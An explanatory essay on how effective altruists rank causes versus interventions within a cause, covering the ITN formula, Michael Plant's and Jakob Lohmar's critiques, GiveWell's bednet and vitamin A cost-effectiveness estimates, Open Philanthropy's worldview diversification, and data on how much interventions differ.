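# Within-cause prioritization and cause selection in effective altruism

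## What the term means and whether the distinction holds

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, Chappell (2023) compares this aim to getting the best return on an investment of moral effort. Effective altruists usually sort their options at two levels. A cause, or cause area, is a broad problem that resources can go to, such as global health, animal welfare or the risks of advanced AI. An intervention is a particular way of working on a problem, such as handing out bednets against malaria or lobbying for laws against caging hens.

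Within-cause prioritization means ranking the interventions within one cause, and cause prioritization, or cause selection, means ranking the causes themselves. A 2025 analysis of how the movement sets its priorities, by researchers at Rethink Priorities, a research organization that works on several causes, adds a third activity called cross-cause prioritization, which ranks individual interventions regardless of cause. Asking whether global health deserves more money than preventing global catastrophes is cause prioritization. Asking whether bednets save more lives per dollar than malaria vaccines is within-cause prioritization, and comparing bednets with a campaign for caged hens is cross-cause prioritization. The researchers use "ranking" to mean placing options on a scale that shows how much better the best is than the next, as well as their order.

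The cross-cause kind is rare, but one example is the Cross-Cause Fund, which Rethink Priorities opened in 2026. It pools donations and divides them among giving funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. For each of these funds, the staff estimate how much good an extra dollar does now and how quickly that figure falls as more money arrives. They then score every fund under 14 worldviews, which are sets of assumptions about how much animals' welfare counts relative to people's, how much the far future counts and how much risk is acceptable. They give each worldview a probability and use the results to decide how to divide the donations. The staff do not yet have the capacity to vet many individual interventions, so they compare whole funds and rely on the fund managers to choose well within each one.

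Usage elsewhere in the movement is looser. The *Intervention evaluation* page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, describes the comparison of interventions as something that happens "normally within a given cause area", but adds that some organizations also compare across causes. The forum's page on cause prioritization calls the choice between areas "arguably more important" than the choice within them. Its definition of cause prioritization includes both the search for the most pressing problems and the comparison of interventions across causes, so a reader who sees the phrase on the forum cannot be sure which the writer means.

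Many donors outside effective altruism also look for the best charity within a field, but they choose the field differently. Oehlsen's *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (2024) notes that many foundations give according to their founders' prior commitments to an issue, a place or an institution. Open Philanthropy's *Strategic Cause Selection*, an early blog post from the large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, describes that first choice as almost entirely "from the heart". In a comment on the 2025 analysis, the philosopher Richard Chappell wrote that effective altruists rank options within a cause as part of a search for the best option overall. He contrasted this with the more common attitude that causes are incommensurable, so donors should find the best charity in whatever area they happen to care about and not worry how it compares with anything else. Chappell added that GiveWell,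 a charity evaluator, had in effect already compared causes when it settled early on global poverty. The Rethink Priorities team agreed about the early years but doubted that the description still fits, because many people now work for institutions or projects whose money can go to only one cause, and rank the options there without considering other causes.

In *The single-factor trap in philanthropy*, Marcus Davis argues that almost nobody really believes causes are incommensurable. Suppose one cause provides fleeting aesthetic experiences for the richest people on earth and another spares millions of factory-farmed animals a lifetime of suffering. Anyone who would put the animals first has compared two causes. Davis argues that funders who refuse to make such comparisons make them anyway, since money spent in one area can't be spent in another. His example is deliberately lopsided, and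 someone could accept it and still not know how to weigh bednets against hens, but it shows that the difficulty of comparing causes is a matter of degree.

### The formula for comparing causes

Effective altruists commonly compare causes with the ITN framework, which judges a problem by its importance, tractability and neglectedness. In its first form the framework was a checklist. Bigger, more solvable and more neglected problems came out ahead, but nobody had a rule for trading one factor off against another, so a huge, crowded problem and a modest, neglected one simply sat side by side. A later version supplies the rule. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's leading figures, set it out in a 2018 handbook chapter, using "scale" for importance and "solvability" for tractability:

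- Scale is the good done per percentage point of the problem solved.
- Solvability is the number of percentage points solved per 1% increase in the resources going to the problem.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one extra dollar brings about.

Scale × solvability × neglectedness = good done per dollar

Suppose the world currently spends $10 million on a problem, each percentage point of the problem solved is worth 10,000 units of good, and 1% more resources would solve another 0.2 points. That extra 1% is $100,000, and it would produce 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000 units of good, or 0.02 units per dollar. The formula gives the same answer. Neglectedness is 1% divided by $100,000, or 0.00001% per dollar, and multiplying the three factors gives 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.00001 = 0.02.

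Now suppose the world already spends $100 million and the other two factors are unchanged. An extra 1% costs $1 million and still buys 2,000 units, so a dollar does a tenth as much good. The usual argument for working on neglected problems is that the first funders take the easiest opportunities, so later money does less good.

If returns did not diminish, neglectedness would not affect the answer. Each $100,000 would solve 0.2 points however much others had spent. With $100 million already spent, an extra 1% would solve 2 points instead of 0.2, so solvability would rise tenfold, neglectedness would fall tenfold, and the answer would stay at 0.02. We would need to know only the size of the problem and the cost of solving a given share of it.

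The multiplication cancels the percentage points and the percentage increases in resources, leaving good done per dollar, the same quantity that an analyst estimates for a single intervention. The figure of 0.2 points depends on what the extra $100,000 would pay for.

### Can anyone rank problems without ranking solutions?

In a doctoral thesis, the philosopher Michael Plant used this observation to challenge the two-step procedure that effective altruists say they follow. They use the three factors to find the best causes, then estimate the cost-effectiveness of interventions within them. Plant points out that "cause" and "intervention" are other words for "problem" and "solution". Money always pays for a particular solution rather than a problem in general, so it is unclear how anyone could rank problems before looking at solutions.

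An altruist can sometimes rule out a whole problem without studying the projects inside it, because a single fact applies to every solution. The problem may be unsolvable by any available means. Plant's example is gun control in the United States, where every solution seems to need a political reform that opponents are strong enough to block. Other people may be about to solve the problem anyway, as when a child has fallen into a shallow pond and somebody is already wading in. Or the problem may be so small that no solution could be worth much, which is how Plant suggests one might think about saving a rare species of beetle. The deciding factors in these cases are solvability, neglectedness and scale, respectively, and each is enough on its own. Plant compares this to planning a holiday, where a traveler can rule out an expensive country without looking up its towns.

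Ranking the problems that remain after screening requires numbers for the three factors, and Plant sees no way to get realistic ones without having actual solutions in mind, even if only vaguely. These must be the best solutions anyone knows of, because the goal is to do the most good. It would be odd to rank poverty below opera houses because some opera projects do more good than some poverty projects. So "poverty is a higher priority than climate change" means that the best known solutions to poverty do more good per dollar than the best known solutions to climate change. But effective altruists call evaluating particular solutions "intervention evaluation", so Plant concludes that, after screening, ranking problems and evaluating interventions are the same step.

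Plant considers some ways of distinguishing between comparing causes and comparing interventions. One is that an analyst of interventions can ignore the size of the whole problem and the money already going to it. But anyone who knows the cost and value of solving a fraction of a problem can extrapolate to the whole, and estimating the difference a project makes requires asking what others will do in its absence. Another suggestion is that people compare causes by intuition and interventions by explicit calculation. Plant grants that this often happens but finds it a flimsy basis for a distinction, since the same estimate would be classified differently depending on whether someone reached it by intuition or by calculation.

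Others in the movement had described the framework differently. Michael Dickens wrote in 2016 that it assesses problems and not solutions. Robert Wiblin defended it that year as a rule of thumb for cases where information is too scarce for a persuasive cost-effectiveness estimate. Plant reads Wiblin as describing the older checklist, which does differ from a calculation, and replies that the difference disappears once the factors multiply into good done per dollar. There may be more room than Plant allows to assess problems separately from solutions. An analyst could estimate solvability by asking how much progress a field's past spending has produced, without considering any particular project. That would be a judgment about the problem as a whole, but it would also be an estimate of average returns, and so a poor guide wherever the best project is far better than the typical one.

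Plant proposes that altruists should first discard the problems whose solutions are all poor, then estimate by intuition how good the best solutions to the remaining problems are, and then check those guesses with explicit calculations. He proposes this because he worries that people discard problems too soon. If a problem has a good solution that nobody has thought of, it will score badly, and few people will then look for the solution. Plant suspects this is partly why effective altruists overlooked mental health.

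Davis similarly concludes that tractability is a property of specific interventions at specific times. People who dismiss wild animal welfare as too hard because nobody can redesign an ecosystem also dismiss targeted projects that are feasible today.

How much this matters depends on who is choosing. A contributor to *Doing good badly*, a forum discussion of Plant's chapters, conceded that only the best intervention counts for somebody who wants to start one charity. But people building a community may be wiser to focus on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) in general, even if the best interventions against it all lie in AI safety, because mapping the risks, making the ethical case and gathering support help many interventions at once. Grantmakers can have a similar interest in choosing whole causes. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*,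 Holden Karnofsky (2013) made finding the most promising causes the main goal of the project that became Open Philanthropy, and treated causes, rather than charities or projects, as the things to choose between. People therefore still have a reason to choose between problems, even though they can't put a number on a problem without thinking about its solutions.

### How finely to divide causes

Plant's argument assumes that everybody knows where one problem ends and the next begins. Jakob Lohmar, a doctoral student in philosophy at Oxford, questioned this in an exchange with the Rethink Priorities authors. Animal welfare can be one cause, or farmed and wild animals can be two, and wild animals can be divided again into vertebrates and invertebrates. If one keeps dividing, one eventually reaches what everybody calls interventions. On this view, causes and interventions do not differ in kind,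 and whether a piece of research counts as cause prioritization depends on the list of causes one started with. If a single cause covered everything, all prioritization would be within-cause. The 2025 analysis used a few broad causes, so it would be unsurprising if most prioritization were within-cause, and this matters when interpreting the analysis's count of staff time at each level.

The movement's list of causes may be changing. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) gives the current list as global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, biorisk and "meta" work on the movement itself. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks.) MacAskill then offers an illustrative list of sixteen, which includes AI safety and has separate entries for AI character, AI welfare, the economic and political rights of AI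 systems, AI-driven persuasion, using AI to improve reasoning and coordination, and AI-assisted coups by small groups.

MacAskill thinks that people confuse themselves by treating "AI" as a cause area. He sees it instead as a set of predictions about the world that affect nearly everything an altruist might care about, including global poverty. The reasons for listing the new areas separately are practical. AI safety has fellowships that train newcomers, and its employers may pay a starting researcher around $1 million a year, counting equity, while many of the other areas have almost no supply of trained people.

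Lohmar used MacAskill's list to sharpen the objection. Suppose a researcher compares work on AI welfare, which concerns the interests that AI systems themselves may have, with work on preventing AI-enabled coups. The same comparison counts as cause selection if the two are separate causes, as they are on MacAskill's list, but as within-cause prioritization if both are grouped under "AI".

The choice of list can also sway a decision by changing how neglected a cause looks. Suppose, for illustration, that donors spend $100 million a year on AI as a whole, including $1 million on AI welfare. A 1% increase costs $1 million if the cause is AI and $10,000 if the cause is AI welfare, so the narrower cause looks a hundred times more neglected. This discrepancy cancels out if someone applies the full formula to the same project and measures every factor on the same basis, but not if they use neglectedness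 alone as a quick test. Davis warns against this shortcut, arguing that the billions of dollars global health receives each year don't show whether one underexplored health project deserves support.

Rethink Priorities accepted part of Lohmar's objection, agreeing that the distinction would collapse in practice if people divided causes so finely that "malaria nets in Uganda" counted as one. It replied that broad and narrow categories still call for different methods, wherever one draws the line. A broad category contains a mix of interventions, so researchers have to judge it by general features such as its size. They can't do a meaningful cost-effectiveness analysis of "animals", but they can do one for a particular campaign, using evidence about that campaign. As the categories shrink, evaluating them gradually becomes more like evaluating an intervention. The distinction is then a matter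 of degree, but researchers can still use it to predict what sort of evidence they will find.

The authors also argued that scope matters separately from size. Researchers who compare plant-based meat with corporate campaigns may be comparing two sub-causes without comparing either with nuclear security. Lohmar answered that the same is true of comparisons everyone accepts as cause prioritization. Helping people alive now and helping people in the far future both fall under human welfare, and nearly any two causes fall under some broader heading. The authors called this a real tension and responded by considering the movement as a whole. If effective altruists compared only vertebrates with invertebrates, they would have given up on cause prioritization in an important sense, however each study was labeled.

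Lohmar thought that narrow studies might still combine into a broader ranking, provided they overlap. If one study ranks farmed animals above present people and another ranks wild animals above farmed ones, then wild animals rank above present people. The authors doubted this because such studies often produce no cost-effectiveness figures, and where they do, the figures come in different units and rest on different standards of evidence. Researchers in global health tend to favor well-tested options, while those who work on catastrophic risks accept speculative ones with a higher expected value. Combining the two sets of results would take further work on moral weights, which measure how much one being's welfare counts relative to another's.

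Chappell has suggested the stricter rule of adding a top-level category only where a deeper principle is at stake, for instance if reducing human suffering and reducing animal suffering turned out to differ in some morally important way. Many concrete causes can then compete within each category. Under this rule, comparing AI welfare with AI-enabled coups seems to be more than a within-cause ranking, because it depends on whether AI systems have any welfare and how much it would count relative to human freedom. Choosing between two projects for preventing coups doesn't depend on either question.

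## How GiveWell and Open Philanthropy rank options inside a cause

Two options within one cause usually share their hardest uncertainties, and these cancel out in a comparison. Suppose a dollar given to hen campaign A improves 40 years of hens' lives, and a dollar given to campaign B improves 10 years by the same amount. A is four times better whatever a year of a hen's life is worth. That value does matter when comparing A with a program for people. Suppose the human program does 5 units of good per dollar, where a unit is the same improvement to a year of human life. If a hen has a moral weight of 0.01, A does 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 units per dollar, far less than the human program. If the weight is 0.9, A does 36 units, about seven times as much as the human program. The two programs are equal at a weight of 0.125, so a donor who can't tell whether the true weight is above or below that can still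 rank A against B, but not against the human program.

GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that malaria kills 0.88% of children under five each year in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and 0.25% in Zambia. If bednets cost the same and work equally well in both countries, a dollar spent on them in the DRC prevents about three and a half times as many deaths, even if the trials exaggerated how well nets work. But that exaggeration would matter if GiveWell compared nets with vaccines, or asked whether to fund nets at all. GiveWell therefore has to estimate how much good each program does, as well as which does more.

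### A GiveWell estimate, step by step

GiveWell mainly counts three outcomes: deaths prevented, years of disability prevented, and increases in consumption (what people can afford to buy and use). GiveWell (2026) describes its cost-effectiveness estimates as the most important single input to its grant decisions, but also as "extremely rough".

In August 2025, for example, GiveWell recommended a $9.6 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) for a campaign in Ituri, a province of the DRC (GiveWell, 2026). The grant pays for delivering 4.4 million mosquito nets that an earlier grant had bought. GiveWell's cost per child covers both buying and delivering the nets, so it credits this grant with only part of the campaign's benefit.

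| Step | GiveWell's figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per child under five reached | $24 | 400,000 children |
| Children who would have slept under a net anyway | 24% | 300,000 additional children |
| Years of protection | 1.5 | 450,000 child-years |
| Yearly death rate from malaria | 1.1% | about 5,000 expected deaths |
| Reduction in those deaths | 50% | about 2,500 deaths prevented |

Dividing the grant by 2,500 deaths gives about $3,800 per death prevented. The malaria death rate is the least certain figure in the table. GiveWell's 25th-to-75th percentile range for it is 0.44% to 1.8%, and the final result varies by a factor of about four across that range.

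Some inputs are compromises between conflicting sources. An outside organization advised giving Ituri low priority, mainly because surveys put its net use in the bottom fifth of the country's provinces. GiveWell suspected that the latest survey team had visited just before or during a distribution, when the old nets were worn out. AMF's own monitoring had found 72% of nets in use 18 months after an earlier campaign, against 77% nationally. For Ituri, GiveWell cut its national estimate of net use by 15%, to 62%. It also estimated a 40% chance that later data would show net use in Ituri more than 10% below the national average.

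GiveWell converts lives and incomes into one unit so that it can add them together. It gives a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for a year. GiveWell (2025) values preventing the death of a five-year-old at 134, a newborn's at 84 and a forty-year-old's at 86. Preventing the loss of a year of healthy life to disability counts for 2.3. Malaria kills children of various ages, and GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) uses 116 for preventing a death under age five. At $3,800 per death prevented, that is about 0.03 units per dollar.

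GiveWell then compares this figure with the good done by giving cash to people who live on about $2.15 a day, counting only their extra consumption. This benchmark is about 0.003 units per dollar. By GiveWell's calculation, the young children's lives saved are enough to make the Ituri campaign about 9 times as good as the benchmark. Those lives are 63% of the benefits. Deaths prevented among older people and higher incomes later in life make up the rest and bring the total to about 14 times the benchmark.

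In the last steps, GiveWell adds 53% for benefits and drawbacks that the main model leaves out, subtracts 25% for doubts specific to the grantee, and subtracts about another 5% for the grant's effects on other funders. The final estimate is 16x.

### Weak evidence and other funders

The adjustment for other funders is small in Ituri because GiveWell saw only a 5% chance that another funder would pay. The Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programs, had never committed to the province and was cutting its budgets after the United States reduced foreign aid. The adjustment is much larger for vitamin A supplements in Guinea, where it removes about a quarter of the estimated benefit in GiveWell's *Helen Keller Intl* (2025).

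An evaluator may also have to depart far from good evidence, as GiveWell has with vitamin A. Eleven large randomized trials found that supplements cut deaths among young children by 19% on average. Most of the trials date from the 1980s and 1990s, when measles and vitamin A deficiency were more common. A very large Indian trial that ended in 2004 found a reduction of only 4%, which could have been chance. Two outside researchers also found signs that disappointing studies had gone unpublished, and correcting for this halved the estimated effect. In a podcast recorded in March 2026, GiveWell staff said they now assume a reduction of between 1% and 11%, depending on the place, with a median of 4%, about a fifth of the trial average. Even so, GiveWell rates its December 2024 vitamin A grant at 25x, because a year's supplements cost only a dollar or two per child.

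GiveWell has less evidence for its estimates of effects on later income. For mosquito nets, it relies on two studies of past campaigns to eradicate malaria and discounts their combined result by 70%. The discount is a judgment about how much to trust the studies, and another careful analyst could choose a different number.

### The funding bar

As of May 2026, GiveWell's funding bar is 6x its benchmark, down from 8x. GiveWell sets the bar at the level where it expects to be able to fund every opportunity above it, so the bar falls when GiveWell expects more money. In *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell staff estimate that the latest cut may lead to about $90 million in additional grants in 2026.

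If GiveWell can fund everything above the bar, it doesn't need to know whether a 16x program is better than a 14x one. It mainly needs its estimates to show whether a program is above the bar, and it doesn't trust them to show even that when the program is close to it. In the vitamin A grant, made when the bar was 8x, GiveWell funded Burkina Faso at 6.9x and the Nigerian state of Adamawa at 7.8x. One reason was that a recent national survey had found widespread vitamin A deficiency in Burkina Faso. It held off on funding three other Nigerian states, all above 10x, because staff did not yet understand which organizations were doing what there.

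GiveWell also has to check how much more money a program can use at that level of cost-effectiveness. In May 2026 it approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets across the DRC from 2027 to 2029. The Global Fund gives no country more than 10% of its malaria money, and GiveWell estimated that 16 of the DRC's 26 provinces would have no mass distribution without the grant. The grant will buy 92 million nets, but GiveWell counts only 46 million as additional. Without it, the Global Fund would have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets, and it is now expected to spend that money on delivery alone. GiveWell again estimates 16x, with a range of 5.4x to 20.8x, and the low end is slightly below the bar.

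Before approving the grant, GiveWell checked whether earlier campaigns in the DRC had worked. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes how its researchers used differences in the timing of provinces' campaigns to compare children born just after a campaign with children born just before it. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* reports that mortality was 16% lower among children born in the year after a campaign, close to the reduction of at most about 14% that GiveWell's model implied. The results for all the later-born groups combined were statistically significant, but the confidence interval for that first year includes zero, so the check supports the model but leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

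*GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, a forum post, objects to calling a charity "full", since almost any project can absorb more money in some way. It is better to specify the level of cost-effectiveness at which a charity is full. After this grant, nets in the DRC have all the money they can use at about 16x, but if AMF's next project came in at 12x, it would still be twice the bar.

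### Lives against incomes

Most lists treat global health as a single cause, but the uncertainties cancel out only when comparing programs with the same kind of benefit. Suppose one program prevents the death of a five-year-old for $5,000, and another doubles 100 people's consumption for a year for the same amount. Under GiveWell's present weights, the first is worth 134 units and the second 100. In early 2019, GiveWell gave a child's death a weight of 48, so the second program would have been worth more than twice as much as the first.

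The 2019 figure came from the personal values of GiveWell's staff, who also gave an adult's death a weight of 85, well above a child's. GiveWell then paid for a survey of people closer to those its grants affect. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* describes how the research organization questioned 1,820 people with low incomes in Ghana and Kenya, partly by asking them to choose between saving lives and handing out cash. Respondents valued preventing deaths more highly than earlier estimates had suggested, and consistently preferred saving children under five. GiveWell raised both weights to 100, then used a 2020 survey of about 70 large donors to vary them by age.

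These weights affect which programs GiveWell funds. It funds few that aim mainly to raise incomes, and says that some of those now below its funding bar might clear it if GiveWell doubled the value it places on consumption. GiveWell staff write in *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* that they are "not satisfied" with the current approach, which lacks a clear rationale and covers only three main outcomes.

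Rankings can also depend on the weight given to disability. GiveWell roughly estimates that $10,000 could correct clubfoot in eight children or prevent two from dying of malaria. It gives a lifetime of clubfoot a weight of 30 and the death of a child aged one to four a weight of 127, so the totals are 240 for treating clubfoot and 254 for preventing malaria deaths. Raising the clubfoot weight by a tenth would reverse the order.

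Still, the disagreement is much narrower than the one about hens. GiveWell's weight for a child's death has risen less than threefold since early 2019, while the two moral weights in the hen example differ by a factor of ninety. A program that leads by a factor of ten will stay ahead under most reasonable changes to the weights within global health, but not under the whole range of views about animals.

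### Worldviews and focus areas at Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy began as a GiveWell project called GiveWell Labs. Its 2012 post on strategic cause selection used "cause" for broad program areas such as American education or the environment. GiveWell's working guess was that most of the variation in how much good philanthropists do comes from which causes they pick. The project took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its main funding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Because it can give to any cause, it has to decide questions such as how much weight to give a hen's welfare.

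Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, makes decisions at two levels. It first divides money among worldviews, and among focus areas such as farm animal welfare that look promising under each. Program officers who specialize in an area then compare grants within it. In a 2016 essay, the organization called the first step "worldview diversification", which means putting substantial resources behind every worldview that the staff find highly plausible. In a 2018 update, it named three worldviews: one that gives very high value to the long-term future, one concerned with people in the nearer term, and one that covers the same nearer term but gives animals significant weight. The list has since changed. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* includes an animal-inclusive worldview and another based on scientific and technological progress.

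The 2018 update gives a reason for not simply scoring every grant in one unit. Doing so would probably send all the money to a single worldview. In the hen example, suppose a donor has $100 and thinks the two moral weights, 0.01 and 0.9, are equally likely. The human program does 500 units of good under either weight. Hen campaign A does 40 units or 3,600, an average of 1,820, so a donor who maximizes the expected total gives everything to hens. Splitting the money equally does 270 units or 2,050, an average of 1,160. Under either weight, the split does more good than one of the all-or-nothing choices and less than the other.

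Coefficient Giving concedes that an investor who knew which stock would do best wouldn't diversify, and that perfect information might likewise favor one worldview. But in the hen example, even a 50% chance favors putting everything into one option, though diminishing returns on hen campaigns would weaken that conclusion. The other reasons for diversifying are not really about maximizing expected good. Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification* appeals to fairness, arguing that people with different values would have agreed to share resources this way before they knew which of them would be rich. It adds that a funder of its size can do a lot of good by the standards of several sets of values, and that its staff disagree about which set is right.

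Within global health and wellbeing, Coefficient Giving uses a common unit, the value of giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving lowers its bar for this work from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. At the new bar, a dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to such a person. For a health program, that means saving a year of healthy life for $100. Coefficient Giving made the change mainly because it expects much more money for global health in the coming years, which makes today's best opportunities worth funding sooner. A secondary reason is that advanced AI, if all goes well, could make the world so much richer that such giving matters less later.

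Coefficient Giving wants its bar to match GiveWell's, because if the bars differ, the same money would do more good if some of it moved to the funder with the higher bar. It estimates that 1,000x on its scale is about 4.5x on GiveWell's. On GiveWell's scale, Coefficient Giving's bar has fallen from about 9x to 4.5x and GiveWell's from about 8x to 6x, so GiveWell is now stricter. Coefficient Giving thinks GiveWell may lower its bar again as the new money arrives. If that doesn't happen, it will consider raising its own bar or giving GiveWell more. The two funders can balance their bars this way because they value similar outcomes and can convert between their scales. To balance bednets against hen welfare, the staff would first have to agree on a hen's moral weight, a question they can leave open because each worldview has a separate budget.

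## How much effort should go to each level

In a 2025 analysis, Rethink Priorities roughly estimated how much work the movement does at each level, based on staff time at ten organizations. About 198.1 full-time equivalents (FTE, each the work of one person employed full time) went to ranking interventions within a cause (89.4%), about 19.5 to ranking whole causes (8.8%), and about 3.95 to ranking interventions across causes (1.8%).

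They worked mainly from public staff lists and short conversations with some of the organizations, and usually classified people by team. All 39 of GiveWell's researchers count as within-cause, even those on its "cross-cutting" team, because that team works across parts of global health. Some other organizations were harder to classify.

| Organization | Within causes (FTE) | Ranking causes (FTE) | Across causes (FTE) |
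|---|---|---|---|
| Global Priorities Institute | 4.2 | 15.8 | 0.6 |
| 80,000 Hours | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rethink Priorities | 30.9 | 1.9 | 3.3 |

The Global Priorities Institute, an academic center, does four-fifths of the work on ranking causes, but it mostly studies foundational questions and seldom compares specific causes. The researchers first estimated that 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, had 3 full-time equivalent staff ranking causes, 1 working across causes and 1 working within them. They reclassified all 5 as "within-cause" after the organization announced that it would focus on AI.

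The researchers describe within-cause work as about 9 times the other two kinds combined, though their own totals give a ratio nearer 8.4. They also defined this work broadly, including about 45 grantmakers at Open Philanthropy and 32 full-time-equivalent staff at the Centre for the Governance of AI, who mainly study possible threats from AI. Leaving out both groups and restoring the original split for 80,000 Hours lowers the ratio to a little over four to one. Within-cause work is much larger than the other two kinds on any reasonable count, but the exact ratio doesn't mean much.

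Most of the cross-cause work in the count was Rethink Priorities' own, and most of that came from the team that wrote the analysis, so the team was arguing for more of the work it does itself. It suggested that the movement may be "radically misallocating" its effort but didn't propose a better split. An equal split would be hard to justify, because many donors can use one good ranking of causes for years, while researchers must reassess interventions for each new place and grant.

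### Strengths and weaknesses of each level

Someone who works on malaria for years learns things that a generalist will miss, including the mistakes in the generalist's model. Specialists can also agree on a measure, such as deaths prevented, and use trials to collect data on it. When they compare two options in the same field, the hardest uncertainties often cancel out. Many donors will also only give to one cause. If a large foundation is committed to climate change, helping it find better climate projects may do more good than arguing that it should have picked another problem.

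The main danger of comparing options only within a cause is finding the best option in a poor cause. A global health expert can spend a career comparing bed nets with vaccines and never ask whether either does more good than a campaign for hens. People who have built careers and institutions around a cause may be reluctant to hear that they should leave it. They also tend to neglect effects on other causes. Suppose a pandemic-prevention project does 6 units of good for global health and another 6 by making a global catastrophe less likely. On each field's list, it would rank below a project that does 10 units of good in that field alone, although its total is 12.

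Ranking causes protects against some of these mistakes. There are fewer causes than interventions to compare, and a researcher who starts from problems is less likely to overlook a whole field than one who starts from familiar projects. It may also be easier to judge how bad an AI catastrophe would be than to predict what one research grant would do about it. But a mistake at this level can rule out every intervention in a cause, and a cause can rank highly even if few of its organizations are ready to use more funding.

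Comparing interventions across causes avoids these problems in principle, but it requires a common scale for children's lives, hens' suffering and tiny changes in the probability of extinction. A modest change to that scale can reverse the ranking of interventions.

### When to choose the cause first

Suppose the options in two causes are all scored in the same unit. In cause A, the typical option is worth 1 and the best is worth 50. In cause B, the typical option is worth 10 and the best is worth 20. A donor who picks the cause with the better typical option chooses B and gets at most 20, whereas comparing individual options across both causes would lead them to the option in A worth 50.

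If A's best option were lowered to 5 and nothing else changed, even a typical option in B would beat everything in A. The donor could then drop A without studying it and spend the time looking for the 20 in B. Choosing the cause first works well when causes differ a lot and the options within each differ less.

The donor must also be able to recognize the best option. If A contains 99 options worth 1 and one worth 50, a random pick is worth about 1.5 on average, and B is a much better bet. Plant's rule of judging a cause by its best known solutions would favor A only after someone had done the research to find the option worth 50.

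### How much options within a cause differ

The best-known evidence comes from health. Ord (2013), in *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, compared 108 health interventions using a 2006 compendium, *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*. The measure was how many disability-adjusted life years (DALYs, years of healthy life lost to illness or early death) each intervention prevents per $1,000. The estimates ran from 0.02 to 300, with a median of 5, so the best intervention was 15,000 times as cost-effective as the worst and 60 times as cost-effective as the median. If a donor had funded them all equally, the top fifth would have produced 80% of the benefit. Even among five ways of fighting HIV and AIDS, educating high-risk groups was about 1,400 times as cost-effective as surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer associated with AIDS.

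In *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (80,000 Hours, 2023), Benjamin Todd looked for the same pattern in other fields. For each dataset, he compared the average of the top 2.5% of options with the mean and median of the whole set.

| Options compared | Top 2.5% relative to mean | Top 2.5% relative to median |
|---|---|---|
| 107 health interventions in developing countries (2006 data) | 11x | 52x |
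| About 200 public health measures in the UK | 15x | 120x |
| US social policies with positive results | 16x | 68x |
| 41 education programs in low- and middle-income countries | 20x | 220x |
| About 20 climate measures | 8x | 18x |

The multiples for the smaller datasets are unreliable, since the top 2.5% of 41 programs is a single program. Todd considers the mean a fairer comparison than the median for a donor who would otherwise choose at random, because a random pick is sometimes one of the best options. But the average of the top 2.5% can't be more than 40 times the mean, even if those programs did all the good, so the table can't show how much better the very best option is than the rest.

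Todd expects the true differences to be smaller than the measured ones. Every estimate contains errors, and options rank at the top partly because their errors happened to be favorable. Researchers who spoke to Todd thought the top estimates should come down by at least half, and perhaps by a factor of ten or more. Past results can also show larger differences than anyone could have predicted, just as lottery tickets are all worth the same before the draw, though one ends up worth a fortune and the rest nothing. Some of the best opportunities are also no longer available, because funders such as the Gates Foundation already pay for most childhood vaccination.

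The correction can be large, and for bednets it was about 15-fold. In the 2006 data they prevented 90 DALYs per $1,000, while GiveWell's 2022 estimate of just under $5,000 per life saved works out at about 6. Todd attributes most of the fall to errors in the original figure and some to the best opportunities no longer being available. The new figure is close to the median of the old list, but nets may still be better than the typical intervention, because the old figures for ordinary interventions may also be too high. Giving What We Can's *A discussion of the data on cost-effectiveness comparisons* no longer relies on the 2006 data for exact figures, but maintains that interventions vary greatly.

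Other gaps in the data may hide some of the variation. Trials seldom cover research or lobbying, which have produced many of philanthropy's greatest successes, and researchers rarely test hopeless ideas. Overall, Todd guesses that the top 2.5% of measurable options are 3 to 10 times as good as the mean option in their cause, and that including options nobody can measure in advance widens the gap by another factor of 2 to 10.

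One critic replied that funders can do better still by combining advantages, for example by paying for advocacy that speeds up a promising technology. Todd answered that each added step brings another chance of failure. Even if 99% of the options in a field achieved nothing, a funder who could always identify the top 1% would do only 100 times as well as the mean.

Todd believes that causes differ by more than this, often by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, so he recommends putting more effort into choosing the cause. The health data contain one case where this is clearly right. The top 2.5% of UK public health measures produce about 15 years of healthy life per £1,000, while the average intervention in developing countries produces 23 per $1,000, so a donor who is free to give anywhere can skip UK public health.

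That comparison is easy because both sides use years of healthy life. Larger claims about the gaps between causes often depend on the value of the far future or the moral weight of animals, which such datasets can't measure. Todd has also said that favorable errors are probably a bigger problem when ranking causes than when ranking solutions, and has tried to allow for this.

### Joining separate rankings

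If specialists have already ranked the options in each cause, combining their lists would save a lot of work. David Moss of Rethink Priorities warned Lohmar that such lists often use different units and standards of evidence. Lohmar agreed and therefore suggested chaining overlapping comparisons, but overlap alone doesn't make the units or the standards of evidence match.

A chain of comparisons can also fail because its links use different measures. Suppose we add a cause C to the original example, with a typical option worth 12 and a best option worth 30. One study compares typical options and ranks B above A, by 10 to 1. Another compares the best options and ranks A above C, by 50 to 30. Chaining the two rankings puts B above C, but C beats B on both measures.

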